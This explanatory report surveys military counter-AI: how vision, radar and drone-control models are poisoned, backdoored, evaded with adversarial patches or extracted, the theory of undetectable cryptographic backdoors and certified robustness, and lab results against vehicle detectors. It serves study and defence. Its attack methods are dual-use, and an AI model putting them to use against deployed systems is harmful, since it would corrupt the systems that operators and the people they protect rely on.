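# Counter-AI in military settings: attacking and defending machine-learning systems, and the difficulty of knowing what works

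## What counter-AI means and what there is to attack

Counter-AI is the effort to deceive, degrade, disable or exploit an opponent's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to protect one's own from such attacks. It has developed alongside the military use of machine learning. Armed forces now have software that identifies vehicles in drone footage, separates radio signals from noise, steers aircraft where satellite navigation fails and suggests targets to commanders. An opponent has reason to look for ways to make that software make mistakes, fail or reveal how it works.

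According to CSIAC (2022), an information centre of the US defence department, AI countermeasures have much the same goals as traditional ones, such as evading detection, but engineers design them specifically to defeat AI. A camouflage net hides a tank from a pilot, for example, while a counter-AI paint pattern makes a detection program miss a tank that the pilot can plainly see. *Pentagon, Rivals to Play Cat and Mouse Game with AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says armed forces could soon be permanently engaged in protecting their own AI while developing ways to attack everyone else's.

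### A term with several meanings

Writers disagree about how much the term "counter-AI" covers. In its narrow sense, it means attacks on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (parameters) learned from data rather than from hand-written rules. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* uses the term this way, treating counter-AI as adversarial machine learning (the academic study of such attacks) applied to national security. Unlike ordinary hacking, these attacks can compromise a system without changing its code.

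American law stays close to the narrow sense. The U.S. Congress' *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, section 6504 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, defines counter-AI as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an "adjacent system". The definition therefore extends beyond the model to whatever connects with it. A missile strike on a data centre seems to fall outside the definition because it involves neither extraction nor manipulation. The definition also covers only attacks, and the same section ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to set up a centre that writes guidance on defending against them.

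Kunertova (2026) takes a much broader view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It considers how an enemy could use cyber, electromagnetic or physical means to attack each of the three things military AI depends on: data, algorithms and computing power. The countermeasures it lists range from hacking and jamming to lasers, gunfire and nuclear weapons tailored for their electromagnetic pulse. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses the term even more loosely, for the general problem of facing an adversary that can use AI to out-think one's own side, which is closer to grand strategy than to attacking any particular system.

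The rest of this report uses "counter-AI" in Kunertova's broad sense, including defence, when discussing what an armed force might do or must guard against. Proofs and laboratory experiments deal almost exclusively with the narrow sense, and for those the report uses the term "attack on a model".

Even in the broad sense, counter-AI does not include using AI as a weapon. A propaganda campaign written by a language model uses AI but does not defeat any. Shooting down drones usually does not count either, because such a defence is counter-AI only if it makes the AI fail. Kunertova lists nets, guns and cheap interceptors among the means against small autonomous vehicles, but a shotgun brings down a self-steering drone in the same way as one that a pilot flies by remote control, so its success is not evidence about the AI on board. Whether jamming counts depends on what it disrupts. Noise on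 a pilot's control link is ordinary electronic warfare, but noise that stops a group of autonomous drones from exchanging the data they need to act together defeats the AI, at least in part.

### How a model learns, and why it errs

To train a program that finds vehicles in aerial pictures, for example, engineers collect pictures in which people have marked the vehicles. They run these through the program and use a formula called the loss function to measure how far its answers are from the correct labels. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the program on pictures they kept out of training. After deployment, in the simplest case, the program's parameters stay fixed and it receives new pictures without labels.

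Nobody tells the program what a tank is. Training favours any pattern in the pixels that separates pictures with tanks from pictures without them. Some of these patterns are features a person would use, such as a turret and tracks. Others may be faint textures, or the kind of ground the tanks in the collection happened to stand on, and these work equally well until somebody changes them.

Models may fail on inputs that people read correctly because they rely on features that do not line up with human perception. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) offers this explanation and calls them "non-robust features". The paper is a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, meant to give the field a common vocabulary. If an attacker disturbs those features in a picture of a tank but leaves the turret alone, any soldier will still see a tank, while many tiny pixel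 changes together change the model's answer.

Models also fail with no enemy involved, because the world drifts away from the training data. *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2025), which describes a programme on battlefield AI security, reports that a significant amount of work has gone into this natural degradation. Deliberate manipulation, which researchers demonstrated as early as 2014, is a harder case because an attacker searches for the change to a picture that does the most harm. The two problems overlap in war. Kunertova points out that developers train military models mostly on synthetic data or data from earlier conflicts, and an enemy can exploit the gap by doing something that those data do not contain.

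### From the camera to the operator

The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, explains the attacks using a hypothetical system that learns to identify enemy armoured vehicles. If that system is on a drone and sends its detections to a human operator, an enemy can also attack the radio link, the computers and the operator. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* (the current name of the centre that Congress ordered) describes the defender's task as keeping such systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That description is a fair guide to the attacks on the model itself.

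The developers first decide what the model should look for, such as all armoured vehicles or one adversary's particular type, and then gather a large number of images. In current wars, many of these come from the front. Kunertova reports that thousands of drone videos of successful strikes are used to train vision models. The enemy has some influence over what those cameras record, which creates an opportunity for poisoning, the corruption of the data from which a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning lowers the model's performance on everything, while targeted poisoning changes its answers only on a few chosen cases. The simplest method is to attach wrong labels to training examples, which requires access to the labelling. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. This seems better suited to drone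 footage, since an enemy decides how its own vehicles look while analysts on the other side label them.

Regular retraining increases the risk of poisoning. Some detectors of attacks on industrial plants are retrained on operating data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals that corrupted sensors would produce, so that the detector later classifies the real attack as normal. A vehicle detector retrained on each month's combat footage would be vulnerable in the same way. Defenders respond by restricting access to the data, recording where each item came from and removing samples that look unlike the rest. Routine accuracy figures usually reveal availability poisoning but may not reveal targeted poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

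The next stage is training, which often takes place on rented computers or builds on a supplier's ready-made model. At this stage an attacker can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017 as the first attack of this kind, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training pictures and changes their labels, so the model learns to associate the patch with the false label. On the battlefield, the trigger might be a marking on a vehicle's roof that makes the model label a tank as a lorry. Backdoors are demanding because they are the only attack in the taxonomy that normally requires control over both the training data and the later input, although an attacker who can alter the training software can also plant one that way. Defenders can search for a pattern that reliably forces one answer,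 or inspect the finished model for signs of tampering and then prune or retrain it. Most of these methods assume a trigger of fixed shape and place, but newer backdoors use triggers that move around the picture or change with it.

Once the drone is in the air, the enemy can still shape what reaches its sensors. An evasion attack changes the input to a model in use so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and a printed or painted version of the alteration is an adversarial patch. Detectors are harder to attack than programs that give one label to a whole picture, because the pattern has to work in many candidate boxes of different sizes. It must also work despite changes in distance, angle and light. The best-established defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked pictures during training and teach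 the model to label them correctly. This takes a great deal of computing and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. Adding another sensor might help, but the evidence on models that combine several kinds of data is mixed, and most of it concerns images with text. Some researchers found more resilience, while others attacked all the inputs at once. Blunter options for the enemy include dazzling the camera and energy-latency attacks, which feed the model inputs that take unusually long to process. An energy-latency attack could matter a good deal on a small onboard computer with a limited battery.

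Each of the detector's outputs also reveals something about how it works. In model extraction, an adversary observes enough inputs and outputs to deduce what the algorithm does in between (Breaking Defense, 2019). Related attacks recover facts about the training data, such as which enemy vehicles the vehicle detector's developers might have had pictures of. Extracting a model from a commercial online service may require little more than an account. An enemy targeting the drone would have to capture one or watch which decoys draw fire, so the natural defence is to prevent the enemy from obtaining the hardware or observing its outputs.

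Other attacks bypass the model's mathematics. Intruders in a network can steal the parameters, alter the software or tamper with detections on their way to the operator. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to existing taxonomies of cybersecurity, and the defences are conventional, chiefly access control. Intruders need prior intelligence about which datasets and processing centres matter. Jamming can cut the drone's link to its operator, but it is limited by the jammer's range and power and by the attacker's knowledge of the signals. Processing the pictures on board and having a rehearsed backup channel both reduce dependence on that link. The enemy can also destroy the data centre that trains the detector or the satellites that relay its data. Shielding and redundancy help protect against this, but they add expense or weight or reduce endurance, which conflicts with the trend towards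 cheap equipment.

The chain ends with a person looking at a screen, usually with little time. The enemy can bury real detections under false ones, or count on the operator to accept a corrupted output because there is no time to question it. The experts Kunertova consulted thought people were more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. The obvious protections are training operators in how the detector fails and checking a second source of information before any strike, but both slow down a system whose main attraction is speed.

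### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), parameters and training data. Few real enemies know this much, but researchers study the case because it shows how a system fares against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

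Reading a model's answers can be enough to attack it. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker changes the input slightly and uses the change in score to choose what to try next. If it returns only a label, the attacker tests inputs along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Withholding the scores therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

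An attacker who cannot query the target depends on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack with full knowledge of that substitute, and then uses the result on the target. This can succeed because different models for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their categories. Demontis and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy cites, found that success depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

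Black-box attacks are easier in the laboratory than they would be on a battlefield. Vassilev and colleagues call them the most practical attacks because they use interfaces open to ordinary users, such as those of a cloud service. An army doesn't let its enemy test a thousand inputs on its vehicle detector. Unless the enemy captures a drone or steals the model, it has to develop its attack on a guess at the target model and rely on the attack transferring to the real one. It may learn that the guess was wrong only after the detector has found its tank.

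### Three questions of verification

Whether counter-AI works is three questions that need different evidence: will a military's defence hold, will its attack work, and can others confirm what it has?

The published record on defence is discouraging. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that withstood known attacks but failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but nobody has an equivalent proof for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Most defences stay in use because they appear to work. A successful test shows that a defence stopped the attacks in the test, but gives little evidence that it will stop the next one. Certified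 robustness offers a stronger guarantee, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's output on a given input, but it holds only for the kind and size of change that the proof covers.

Military attackers do not know an enemy's sensors, training data or latest software update, whereas researchers typically test attacks in simulation or in physical settings with what the Lifeboat Foundation calls "relatively pristine control". Evidence from crime suggests that attacks do not always need to be sophisticated. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred images and had used no optimised patterns. But fraudsters can try again the next day and see whether the page gets through. A military attacker may never find out whether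 an attack worked, because complex systems also break down by themselves and, as Kunertova notes, foreign interference is then hard to tell from a malfunction.

Counter-AI is harder to show to outsiders than missiles, which a state can parade or let inspectors count. Demonstrating an attack on a model shows the opponent what to train against, and explaining a defence brings the opponent closer to white-box knowledge. Kunertova therefore advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity", projecting resilience while keeping its sensitive AI assets a black box to adversaries. She adds that this ambiguity should not weaken accountability inside the alliance. If a state follows this advice, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its counter-AI works.

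## What theory proves about attacks, defences and hidden triggers

Mathematical proofs do not depend on what armed forces choose to reveal. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, whichever model or enemy is involved, but real cameras, vehicles and suppliers rarely match those assumptions.

### How small changes add up

The simplest tank detector multiplies each input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, by a weight and adds up the results. The score is w·x, where x is the list of inputs and w is the list of weights. Suppose a positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "no tank". An attacker who wants to hide a tank and can change each input by at most ε lowers the score the most by reducing every input that has a positive weight by ε and raising every input that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

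If a picture has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the detector's mean absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100. Changing every input by ε = 0.02, or 2% of the brightness range, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 2.0. A picture that scored +1.5 now scores −0.5, and the detector misses the tank. Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has the same magnitude and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

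Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set out this argument and extended it to neural networks. They argued that networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over short distances. An attacker can therefore use the gradient, which shows how the loss (the measure of error used in training) responds to a small change in each input. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The change to the picture is η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss. Calculating it takes little compute because it uses the same method that training uses to compute gradients. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, this gives the exact worst case. For deep networks it is an approximation, but it misled most of the networks they tested.

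Why it works on deep networks is less clear. Many networks consist of many flat pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces. The path between them also crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption of near-linearity. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) also object, in the survey *Security Matters*, that some attacks change only one pixel or a handful of them, so they cannot depend on thousands of tiny changes adding up. Attackers seem able to use either many faint changes or a few strong ones.

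A separate argument uses the geometry of high-dimensional space, where nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner ball with 99% of the radius holds only about 0.004% of the volume. In *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) consider a class whose examples are spread through such a ball without bunching near the centre, and a model that gives a different answer just outside it. Almost every example then lies near the edge, where a small change can move it outside the ball. They conclude that robustness requires either tightly concentrated data or a model that bases its decision on few dimensions. The theorem shows that small changes can produce wrong answers, but not how an attacker could make those changes to a physical object, for example with paint.

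### The price of robustness

Adversarial training usually somewhat reduces a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and theorists disagree about whether it has to. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes the dispute. Ilyas and colleagues proved that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict, while Stutz and colleagues argued that the conflict depends on whether the attacked images still resemble natural data.

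One way to see why accuracy and robustness might conflict is to treat attacked pictures as a second population, so that a model's robustness is its accuracy on that population. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) connects this idea with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which a model that does well on some populations must do badly on others. The theorem proves only that such populations exist, so ordinary and camouflaged tanks may not be an example.

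*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) examines how fast errors can fall as training data grows, and identifies a range of attack sizes for which no method can achieve the best possible rate on both ordinary and attacked inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified models on data that form bell-shaped clouds. In this setting, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

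Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove an upper limit on the distance between a robust classifier's decision boundary and the ideal one. The limit is proportional to ε, the maximum size of the attack, where the ideal boundary is regular enough, and to √ε otherwise, so robustness against smaller attacks distorts the boundary less. The result assumes a class of models flexible enough to draw complicated boundaries, whereas earlier proofs that robustness conflicts with accuracy concerned simpler classes. This is mildly encouraging for an armed force, but the limit includes constants that depend on the data, and nobody can specify the distribution of images that a drone will capture in the next war.

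*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite a prompt before a language model receives it. If a filter treats nearly identical prompts in nearly identical ways and leaves harmless prompts unchanged, it cannot remove every failure. A prompt on the border between harmless and harmful has harmless prompts arbitrarily close to it, so the filter must leave it unchanged too. The theorem does not cover filters that reject some prompts outright, because they treat some nearly identical prompts very differently.

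### What a certificate covers

A defender who cannot make a model robust to everything may still want a guarantee against small changes. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee. The defender adds random noise to a picture many times, runs every noisy copy through the model and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise (its standard deviation), pA the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. Then no change to the picture shorter than R can alter the result, where

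R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.32.

The proof works because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. After a short move, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the vote changes most when the model's boundary is a flat sheet at right angles to the move. For such a model, a move of 0.32 cuts the winning answer's share of the vote in the example from 90% to exactly 50%. The proof does not depend on what is inside the model, so smoothing works on networks far too large for other methods of proof.

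A radius of 0.32 is small, however. Spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, it allows a change of 0.0032 to each, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The attack in the worked example changed each input by 0.02, so its length is 2.0, well outside the certified radius. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, and shifting each of them by 0.5 gives a length of about 43, or 135 times the radius. The certificate does not cover such a patch, which might or might not fool the model.

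Stronger noise would not close that gap. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 4σ, even if every copy gets the same answer. To reach 43, σ would have to be about 11, more than ten times the range from black to white, and no tank would remain visible. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best smoothed model was correct and certified on 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as they raised the noise to certify larger radii.

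Certification is also slow. In the 2019 experiments, certifying each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate. Models should also be trained with noise, since *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that those trained only on clean pictures rarely earn useful certificates. Because the method estimates probabilities from samples, it has a small chance, 0.1% in most of these experiments, of certifying too large a radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) regards even that as unacceptable for security-critical uses. It develops networks whose output provably cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes, and scales them up to billions of parameters. Their guarantee involves no chance, but it still covers only changes below a stated length.

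Cullen, Montague and colleagues, who include a researcher at Australia's defence science organisation, raise a more basic problem in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Suppose a tank's crew paints it before a drone takes the picture, and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "lorry". The defender then has a certificate for "lorry". Researchers can overlook this problem in the laboratory because they know the correct label of every test picture, but a drone operator does not. Cullen and colleagues also give the example of a model that returns the same answer for every input, which would be useless even though all its answers could be certified.

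Certificates can help an attacker, because someone who knows the published radius can avoid searching within it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to certificates, and argue that they currently provide a reliable warning only when one is missing.

### Why exact verification is hard

Another way to get a guarantee is to analyse the network itself. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a verifier knew which units were on (passing on a positive number) for the inputs being checked, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard software could quickly check whether any of those inputs broke a given rule. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

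Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running it through the network, but no known method can quickly find one, or prove that none exists, in every case. A fast general verifier would also solve many other problems for which computer scientists have sought fast methods for decades without success.

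NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, lets some units temporarily break the on/off rule, repairs them one at a time and splits the problem into cases only when repair fails. It proved several properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 units, for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. One proof showed that the network never reported "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. By 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not progressed beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and even those needed special training that limited what they could learn.

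Theorists have since looked for restrictions that would make the problem easier, mostly without success. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that the difficulty grows with the number of inputs and layers. Under a standard assumption about computing, simple enumeration is close to the best possible method for several of these problems. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that making the network extremely narrow does not help either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks that run repeatedly on their own output, as a control system might. It shows that even approximating the worst output is NP-hard when layers are only four units wide. If there is no limit on the number of repetitions, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

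Developers can use an incomplete verifier, which replaces the exact network with a simpler approximation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that such a verifier avoids exponential running time but may fail to prove properties that are true. If it gives no certificate, developers cannot tell whether the model is weak or the approximation is too crude.

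All this burdens a defender more than an attacker, because the defender has to rule out every input that would work as an attack. The attacker needs only one, and gradient methods often find one without solving the general problem.

Vision poses a further difficulty because no formula specifies which arrangements of pixels show a tank, whereas Katz and colleagues could state their rule in terms of distances and courses. A proof about a vehicle detector therefore usually establishes only that small changes to a particular picture won't change the detector's answer, and it has the weaknesses that Cullen and colleagues describe.

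### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The results so far assume that the model's developers are honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about the case where a customer leaves training to a dishonest supplier. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

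The first method works on any model, provided the customer can only send it inputs and read the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a signature checker to the model and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When an input does contain one, the checker sets the answer. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as much of modern cryptography does. If so, nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. A customer who could examine the parameters might still notice the checker.

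In the second result, the customer sees everything, including the parameters and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in generating the random numbers. The supplier's numbers look random but contain a hidden pattern, and adding the key to an input reverses the model's answer. To detect the pattern, the customer would have to efficiently solve lattice problems that underpin new encryption standards or, in another version, a similarly hard problem about graphs. But the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer and random features, which are far simpler than a modern vehicle detector. An opponent who has seen the trigger in use can also copy it easily.

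Undetectable backdoors make it hard to certify that a model is robust. Suppose a training method always produced a perfectly robust model. If a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in it, the result would pass every efficient inspection and yet have an adversarial example close to every input. Further training might not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build signature backdoors that survive it unchanged. Smoothing can neutralise a trigger smaller than a chosen size, but a supplier who knows that size can design a larger one. The customer could instead demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed program with genuinely random numbers. That proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it does not protect a customer who also relies on the supplier to design the model.

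Work published in 2026 has tried to bring the theory closer to real systems. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the earlier white-box proof relies on knowing the random distribution from which honest parameters are drawn, which isn't known for a ready-made model. It also notes that extending the proof to arbitrary networks depends on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* adapts the cryptographic ideas to the convolutional and transformer networks used in modern image classification.

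*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest proof for deep networks. It shows that even unlimited computing power would not let a customer reliably distinguish its backdoored models from honest ones. The networks must have a random first layer that compresses the input and never changes during training, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is the reverse of a normal evasion attack. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them, whereas the dishonest supplier knows one in advance.

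Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the lattice version of the 2022 result, people without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can. So a backdoor may be impossible to detect and still give its owner no special advantage.

Tyukin and colleagues study a simpler attack, in which an insider adds or alters one unit in a finished network so that it gives a chosen answer on one particular input. The defender checks the network against a secret set of test cases. With 100 dimensions and a million test cases, one setting of their formula puts the probability that the attack fails below one in 10¹⁹, even though the attacker never sees the tests. The theorem assumes that the target input is random, so the guarantee would not cover a photograph of a real tank, which may closely resemble pictures in the test set.

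### From theorem to battlefield

The backdoor proofs assume that the attacker already controls how the model is built, which is the hardest part of the job. To get that control, an enemy state would need to control a supplier, recruit an insider or break into a developer's network. It would be easier to poison the training data by planting tampered footage where the other side will collect it, but Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor made this way would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because existing statistical methods can find traces of it.

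The attacker then has to deliver the trigger. A digital signature normally fails if a single bit is wrong, and dust, changing light and image compression could all introduce errors into one painted on a tank. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make the trigger more tolerant of such errors. Even so, these backdoors seem better suited to an intruder who can edit the data stream than to a crew painting the trigger on its tank.

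Evasion attacks have a similar problem. In the linear example, the attacker knew the sign of every weight. Suppose instead that all the weights have the same magnitude and the attacker must guess their signs from a substitute model. If 60% of the guesses are right, the score falls by only 0.4, to +1.1, and the tank is still detected. To push the score below zero, the attacker must get more than seven-eighths of the signs right. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows why a proof that a harmful change exists is weak evidence that an enemy without access to the model can find it.

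The attacker also controls only part of the picture. If the tank covers 400 of the 10,000 inputs, changing each of them by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.08. Even with perfect knowledge of the weights, an attacker would have to change every input on the tank by more than 0.375, over a third of the brightness range, to turn the score of +1.5 negative. The resulting pattern would be plainly visible, but that may not matter to an attacker who needs to fool only the machine. A defender's certificate would give no guarantee against it, because the change has a length of over 7.5, more than 20 times the radius in the earlier example.

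Certificates leave out other changes besides paint. Fog can alter every pixel, and Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image. Adding an inflatable decoy to a picture of an empty field is more than a small change, and a model that labels the decoy "tank" may be doing exactly what it was trained to do.

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, regard formal verification of such systems as extremely difficult at best and argue that adaptive attackers may get round any single published defence. Given these limits, they advise combining protections across the whole supply chain, including cryptographic protection of data, checks on the people who label it and ordinary computer security. These measures don't make the model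 itself more robust, but they can deny an enemy the access that many of the attack proofs assume.

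## Laboratory experiments on misleading a model in use

Digital experiments measure how often an attacker would find a harmful change to a model's inputs, which a proof that one exists leaves open. Researchers decide what the attacker knows about the model, run a program that searches for such changes, and count how many of the model's answers become wrong.

Most of these searches use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that the program starts from a random change within the permitted size. After each step, the program cuts back any value over the limit, and it may take a thousand steps. To design a patch, the program changes only the pixels inside the patch and averages the effect over many pictures, angles and lighting conditions.

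### Vehicles seen from above

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested patches for car roofs on 843 pictures from a fixed camera above a side street. They kept 63 for testing and used the rest to adapt YOLOv3, a widely used detector that gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users normally count a score above 0.5 as a detection. The attacker had to use one pattern for every car and design it without seeing the test pictures. The table gives the average score for cars when the defender had adapted the detector without any special defence.

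| Test | What the attacker had | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | The defender's starting model and training pictures | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Side street | The defender's final model as well | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Car park filmed from a drone | The defender's starting model and training pictures | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Car park filmed from a drone | The defender's final model as well | 0.94 | 0.43 |
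| Much smaller detector (YOLOv11n) | A patch designed for YOLOv3 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

On the side street, both patches lowered the average car's score well below the detection threshold. The patch designed for YOLOv3 was much less effective against the smaller detector. That test most resembles war, because an enemy rarely knows which detector the other side has installed, though the attacker in the test still knew the scene far better than an enemy would.

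A defender can sometimes still find a car that the detector scores low. Average precision measures how reliably a detector ranks cars above everything else in the picture, and on the side street it was still 0.95 under the stronger patch. The patched cars scored low, but almost everything else scored lower, so a defender who suspected patches could have lowered the threshold and recovered most of them. This would not have worked for the starting model, which had never seen the street and whose average precision fell from 0.89 to 0.19. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports both scores and average precision in its digital tests, to check whether a fall in score makes detection worse. But 63 pictures of one street cannot show how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause elsewhere.

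### Radar and thermal images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds pictures from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. The detector's average precision was 96.7% on ordinary radar pictures. Under attack, it missed 41% of the objects, compared with about 30% under the best earlier patch method, and raised about one false alarm per picture. The altered pictures also misled five detectors that the attacker had not used, though all five were related designs from the YOLO family.

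*SAIPAS* (2025) simulates corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that return a strong radar echo and that an army could actually place around a target. With three reflectors, the recognition model was wrong 41% of the time. The error rate rose to 69% with four and 82% with eight, which leave at least two visible from any direction. Attacks designed on small substitute models also worked on other models, but much less well on some of them.

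Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *SRAW-Attack* that radar recognition models tend to rely too much on the background. Their attack exploits this by slightly warping the image, with separate limits on how much the target and its surroundings can be warped. A model with this fault may also perform badly in a new theatre of war, even if nobody tries to mislead it.

Results for thermal cameras vary even more. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) presents patterns for cold patches that a person could wear. In digital tests, the attack succeeded against the YOLOF detector 97% of the time on one set of images and 57% on another. Against the RetinaNet detector, it succeeded between 20% and 53% of the time. The results varied this much even though the researchers optimised a separate pattern for each combination of detector and image set.

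### Drones that learn by trial and error

Some drones steer using a policy, a model that turns observations into actions. Developers train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and receives numerical rewards for good results. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that these policies are sensitive to altered observations, much as image models are. An attacker can also choose alterations that push the policy towards a particular action.

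*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) applies PGD to a drone that must avoid moving obstacles. The attacker needs to know the drone's policy, which the paper suggests could be reconstructed from ADS-B, the unencrypted signals in which aircraft broadcast their position and speed. That is plausible for a delivery drone, but a military has good reason not to let a drone broadcast its position during a mission. Policies trained on attacked observations were more consistently safe, but they flew less efficient routes.

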